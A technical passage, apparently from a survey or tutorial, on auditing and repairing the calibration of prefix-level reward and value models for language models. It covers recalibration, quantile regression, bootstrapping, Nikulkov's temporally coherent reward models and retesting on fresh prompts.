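A scorer trained on prefixes can still fail because its labels came from a different policy. Labels from a stronger policy make the estimates too high, as Qiao and colleagues found, and labels from a weaker one make them too low. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that rollout-based step values can be too low, which leads a search to discard reasoning that could have succeeded. It also describes DuaShepherd, which has separate outputs for the correctness of the steps so far and the chance of eventual success. If a scorer mixes these two quantities, adding a second output fixes the problem more directly than rescaling the first.

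A scorer's accuracy also depends on its training prompts. Nikulkov trained a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B to score prefixes, using the Skywork preference dataset. Given only the first half of each response, the model picked the better response in 84.6% of held-out Skywork pairs. On two other preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Helpful-Harmless, its accuracy was 71.1% and 58.0%. Accuracy on complete responses also fell, from 92.1% to 75.4% and 62.6%, so differences between the datasets, rather than a specific weakness on prefixes, account for much of the loss.

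Noise in rollout labels is less harmful than it looks. Suppose $K$ of $N$ rollouts from a prefix succeed, and training minimises the cross-entropy

$$-\frac{K}{N}\log f - \Big(1-\frac{K}{N}\Big)\log(1-f).$$

Since the average of $K/N$ is the true success probability $m$, the expected loss is $-m\log f-(1-m)\log(1-f)$. Its derivative is zero at $f=m$, so the noise does not bias the target. However, a model trained on too little data may memorise the noise. Its estimates on new prompts would then be too spread out, giving a slope below 1.

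*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* replaces this loss with the probability of the observed count under a Beta-Binomial distribution. The model then predicts both a success probability and how reliable that prediction is. Using the reliability estimate to choose among 16 responses raised average accuracy over four benchmarks by 1.3 to 3.4 points compared with the standard scorer, depending on the base model. But cross-entropy on $K/N$ is already the ordinary binomial likelihood divided by $N$, so we should not expect the new loss to correct a bias in the estimates, and it did not in Qiao and colleagues' tests.

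### Recalibrating at each checkpoint

The cheapest repair leaves the scorer alone and corrects its output. On a set of prompts reserved for this purpose, the developer fits a separate line at each checkpoint $t$ by minimising

$$\sum\,(Y - a_t - b_t S_t)^2$$

over all responses. The minimiser is the Mincer-Zarnowitz intercept and slope, so the corrected estimate $a_t + b_t S_t$ has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 by construction. A line can produce probabilities outside the range from 0 to 1. Fitting $\sigma(a_t + b_t \operatorname{logit} S_t)$ with cross-entropy avoids this. So does isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing curve and recovers $E[Y \mid S_t]$ if that average rises with the estimate.

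Recalibration should therefore fix constant bias and a wrong slope. It fully repairs the permanently compressed scorer in the two-method problem, turning 0.65 back into 0.8 and 0.75 back into 1. It also returns the scorer that closes half the gap each time to 0.8 at the first checkpoint. At the second, the best-fitting line turns that scorer's estimates of 0.825 and 0.625 into 0.97 and 0.68, but the true values are 1.0 and 0.6. The recalibrated estimates average 0.825, so the estimate still rises by 0.025 on average between the checkpoints. Recalibration doesn't help a scorer that forgets earlier text, because its slope is already 1.

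The correction also can't improve the ranking of continuations at one checkpoint, because it is an increasing curve and so keeps their order. It can help a search that compares prefixes of different lengths, since each length gets its own correction.

Park and colleagues tried temperature scaling (which divides all log-odds by one constant), isotonic regression and binning on process reward models. These methods worked reasonably well when a scorer overestimated everything by a similar amount, but typically failed on the harder AIME problems. The team then replaced the scorer's output layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the success probability from its internal representation of the text. For the quantile at level $q$, the loss against the rollout average $\hat V$ is

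$$q\,\max(0,\hat V-f) + (1-q)\,\max(0,f-\hat V).$$

Its minimiser is the value that $\hat V$ falls below with probability $q$. This layer can use the contents of the prefix to correct an estimate, so it can remove some drift that a curve fitted to $S_t$ alone would leave.

Ma and colleagues used *conditional optimal transport*, which learns the whole set of quantiles as one increasing curve, so a higher quantile cannot fall below a lower one. Qiao and colleagues used an ensemble whose weights shift toward the lower estimates, and added a second network that favours the scorers it predicts will be reliable on the prefix. The table gives the range of expected calibration errors across language models, or across benchmarks for Qiao and colleagues. The first two papers' figures are for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

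| Study and method | Problems | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, quantile regression | MATH500 | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.09 to 0.15 |
| Park and colleagues, quantile regression | AIME | 0.24 to 0.51 | 0.004 to 0.10 |
| Ma and colleagues, quantile regression | MATH | 0.17 to 0.44 | 0.05 to 0.38 |
| Ma and colleagues, optimal transport | MATH | 0.17 to 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.24 |
| Ma and colleagues, quantile regression | AIME | 0.56 to 0.77 | 0.42 to 0.55 |
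| Ma and colleagues, optimal transport | AIME | 0.56 to 0.77 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
| Qiao and colleagues, weighted ensemble | Four image benchmarks | 0.15 to 0.32 | 0.11 to 0.22 |

Some of these improvements are easier to achieve than they look. The error of 0.004 is for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, where the model solves 0.4% of problems, so a scorer that always returned zero would do about as well. Ma and colleagues' MATH figures include the problems they used to fit the correction. Their version of quantile regression did much worse on AIME than Park and colleagues' original, so the result seems to depend heavily on the data and the implementation. For one pairing of scorer and language model, optimal transport raised the mean squared error from 0.14 to 0.22. Ma and colleagues warn that their method inherits the original scorer's ranking and is sensitive to a change of problems.

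A drift test should also use the mean rather than a quantile. Park and colleagues evaluated the median and deliberately used the 10% quantile to decide how many solutions to sample. Ma and colleagues average over the quantiles, which gives the mean to test.

The cautious quantile worked well. When the uncorrected scorer set the number of samples, Llama-3.2-1B solved 23% of MATH500 problems. When the corrected scorer set it, the model solved 46%, close to the 48% it reached with a fixed 64 samples per problem, and used 64% as many samples as that fixed budget. The original scorer picked the final answer in each case, so the gain came from more accurate absolute scores, not better ranking.

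### Retraining on the final outcome

If recalibration isn't enough, the developer can retrain the scorer on every prefix, with the final judgment as the target:

$$\sum_t (Y - S_t)^2.$$

The conditional mean $M_t$ minimises this loss, as it does cross-entropy. With enough data from the right policy, training on this loss should correct failures on every test in the audit, including those that use features of the text. Value pretraining in VC-PPO, which stopped the collapse in response length, is a repair of this kind.

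Training on outcomes needs a lot of data. *Le Critique* (2026), a paper on value models for language-model training, notes that a single outcome is an unbiased sample of the conditional mean but can have high variance. In the two-method problem, the outcome after an estimate of 0.8 has a variance of 0.16, while the next ideal estimate has a variance of 0.04. A scorer trained on too few outcomes may still fail at early checkpoints, where the labels are noisiest.

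### Learning from the next estimate

*Bootstrapping*, or temporal-difference learning, uses the less noisy target. The loss is

$$\sum_{t<T} \big(S_t - \mathrm{sg}[S_{t+1}]\big)^2, \qquad S_T = Y,$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop-gradient", means that training treats the next estimate as a fixed number. The minimiser at each checkpoint is $E[S_{t+1} \mid H_t]$. At the last checkpoint before the judgment, this is $E[Y \mid H_t]$, the correct value. The checkpoint before it then learns the average of correct values, and so on back to the start.

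The stop-gradient matters. If training moves both estimates in each pair toward each other, Nikulkov shows, the minimiser becomes

$$S_t = \tfrac12\big(S_{t-1} + E[S_{t+1} \mid H_t]\big),$$

which ties each estimate to the past as well as the future. In the two-method problem, a model trained this way would return 0.6 after the better method instead of 0.8. Its next estimate would average 0.7, and 80% of the responses would succeed. The penalty for jumps would have created the under-reaction that the audit is meant to detect.

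Bootstrapping targets predictable revisions, so it should fix drift with position and correlated revisions, but it may not fix the terminal error. If the estimates at the second checkpoint are compressed, the first checkpoint's estimates are trained toward their average and become compressed too, with no drift between the two. Only the final judgment can correct this, and its influence has to pass back through every later checkpoint. An auditor should therefore repeat the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression after this repair, even if the revisions no longer show drift or correlation.

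*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same trade-off in Sutton's 1988 work, where bootstrapping learned a five-state random walk from less data than training on outcomes required. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that the two methods have the same ideal target. Its robot reward model gave more consistent estimates over time with bootstrapping, but the bootstrapping loss directly trains for that consistency, so the result is weak evidence that the estimates were more accurate.

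Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, mix the two targets. Their training target for the estimate at token $t$ is

$$z_t = \lambda^{T-t}\,Y + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1} S_{t+k}.$$

The target is the outcome when $\lambda = 1$ and the next estimate when $\lambda = 0$. If the later estimates are correct, every term in the target has mean $M_t$. The weights sum to one, so the minimiser is again $M_t$. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to the outcome, which makes persistent bias less likely but noise more likely. *Le Critique* advises against low values of $\lambda$ in language-model training because they make the target depend on the value model's own errors.

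Maystre and colleagues prove that bootstrapping can need far less data. In their example, a sequence passes through several layers of $W$ states each, and any state can lead to any state in the next layer. Bootstrapping pools data from sequences that start in different states and later reach the same one. For large samples, this makes the mean squared error of the first-layer estimate $W$ times smaller than it would be without bootstrapping.

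In text, two different prefixes never become the same prefix, however similar their endings. If a model stored a separate number for each prefix, the two methods would therefore give identical estimates. Any advantage for a language-model scorer must come from the network treating similar prefixes alike, and Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't strictly apply to such a network. In their experiments on four text-classification datasets, the mixed target still improved accuracy on both prefixes and full texts. With OPT models, the gain was comparable to using a base model ten times larger.

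### Nikulkov's temporally coherent reward models

Nikulkov applied both ideas to reward models trained on preference pairs. The loss for each pair adds two penalties to the standard preference loss $L_{\text{pref}}$, summed over the tokens of both responses:

$$L_{\text{pref}} + 0.1\sum_t \big(S_t - \mathrm{sg}[S_{t+1}]\big)^2 + 0.01\sum_t \big(S_t - \mathrm{sg}[S_T]\big)^2.$$

$S_T$ is now the model's own score at the end-of-response token. The *smoothness* penalty is bootstrapping, and the *lookahead* penalty is outcome regression with the model's final score in place of an independent label. Once the later estimates are right, both penalties have the same minimiser, $E[S_T \mid H_t]$, so they don't conflict. Neither can correct an error in the final score, so a test against an independent label may still fail.

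The paper compares this method with standard training and with a version of Maystre and colleagues' smoothing, using $\lambda = 0.95$. All the models learned from the same 90% of the Skywork dataset. The table shows how often each model picked the preferred response in a held-out pair.

| Base model | First half: standard | First half: smoothing | First half: Nikulkov | Complete: standard | Complete: Nikulkov |
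|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% | 52.6% | 63.5% | 83.9% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4% | 64.5% | 78.1% | 90.3% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 62.0% | 74.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1% | 86.3% | 88.7% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | – | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 71.7% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |

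Nikulkov's method beat smoothing by 2 to 14 points on all six models where the paper compares them. One reason may be that smoothing gives the final score less direct influence on tokens far from the end. The smoothing penalty has a weight of 0.1, and the final score's share of the target shrinks by 5% with each token of distance. More than about 45 tokens before the end, the final score therefore has less direct influence than under Nikulkov's constant weight of 0.01. A larger $\lambda$ or a heavier penalty might close some of the gap. The comparison provides little evidence about Maystre and colleagues' original method, which trains a classifier on known outcomes.

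Models that score text by a ratio of two language models' probabilities did better than Nikulkov's on the first halves of responses at the smallest sizes (73.6% at 0.6B), but were 6 to 11 points worse on complete responses.

Too much regularisation makes the final score less accurate. With the smoothness penalty alone on Llama 3.1 8B, raising its weight from 0 to 3 lifted first-half accuracy from 53.4% to 82.1% and lowered accuracy on complete responses by about one point. At a weight of 10, first-half accuracy fell to 76.7% and complete-response accuracy to 87.3%. The lookahead penalty does harm at much smaller weights. First-half accuracy peaked at 80.3% with a weight of 0.03, and at 0.1, accuracy on complete responses had dropped from 92.6% to 88.3%.

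Nikulkov writes that the stop-gradient slows this damage, but the published tables show the opposite. At a lookahead weight of 1, accuracy on complete responses is 72.8% with the stop-gradient and 83.8% without it, and accuracy is lower with the stop-gradient at every weight from 0.03 up. Either the tables' labels are swapped or the conclusion is wrong, so a developer should test both versions.

Nikulkov also used the repaired model, without further training, as the value model in PPO, which cut peak memory by 27% and time per step by 19% with similar reward scores on held-out prompts. The repaired model ranks half-finished pairs better, but this does not show that its estimates are efficient, and the positive residual correlation in Nikulkov's test suggests that they still under-react.

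### Retesting a repaired scorer

If a developer adds the failed test to the training loss, for example by penalising correlated revisions or excess movement, the model can satisfy many such penalties by varying its estimates less, until it resembles the constant scorer. Penalties that shrink jumps move the model partway towards that scorer. In the two-method problem, training without the stop-gradient reduces the variance of the estimates at the first checkpoint from 36% of the outcome's variance to 4%.

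Training the scorer on outcomes discourages flat estimates because they predict outcomes badly. Developers should therefore train it on a forecasting loss and use the audit's statistics only for testing.

The same data can't serve for both repair and retest. A recalibration curve has a slope of 1 on the prompts used to fit it, even if it fails everywhere else. The retest should follow four rules:

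1. *Use fresh prompts.* The developer must not have used them to train the scorer, fit a correction, or choose $\lambda$ or the weight of a penalty. If the first retest fails and leads to another repair, the next retest needs new prompts again.
2. *Hold back some predictors.* If the repair corrected for length and formatting, the auditor should test topic, hedging and others that the developer did not use. A model that predicts drift must learn from the repaired scorer's errors, since the old errors may be gone and new ones may have appeared.
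3. *Repeat the ranking test.* The repaired scorer should choose among continuations of the same prefix at least as well as the old one. The auditor can run both scorers on the same continuations and rollouts, which makes the comparison more precise and adds little cost.
4. *Check the finished responses.* Accuracy on complete responses should not fall, because a scorer can forecast its own final score more closely simply by making that score less informative.

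If the repair reduces both drift and the gain from choosing, it has probably flattened the estimates. A system that relies on rankings may then do better with the original scorer and a separate recalibrated output for decisions that depend on absolute levels.
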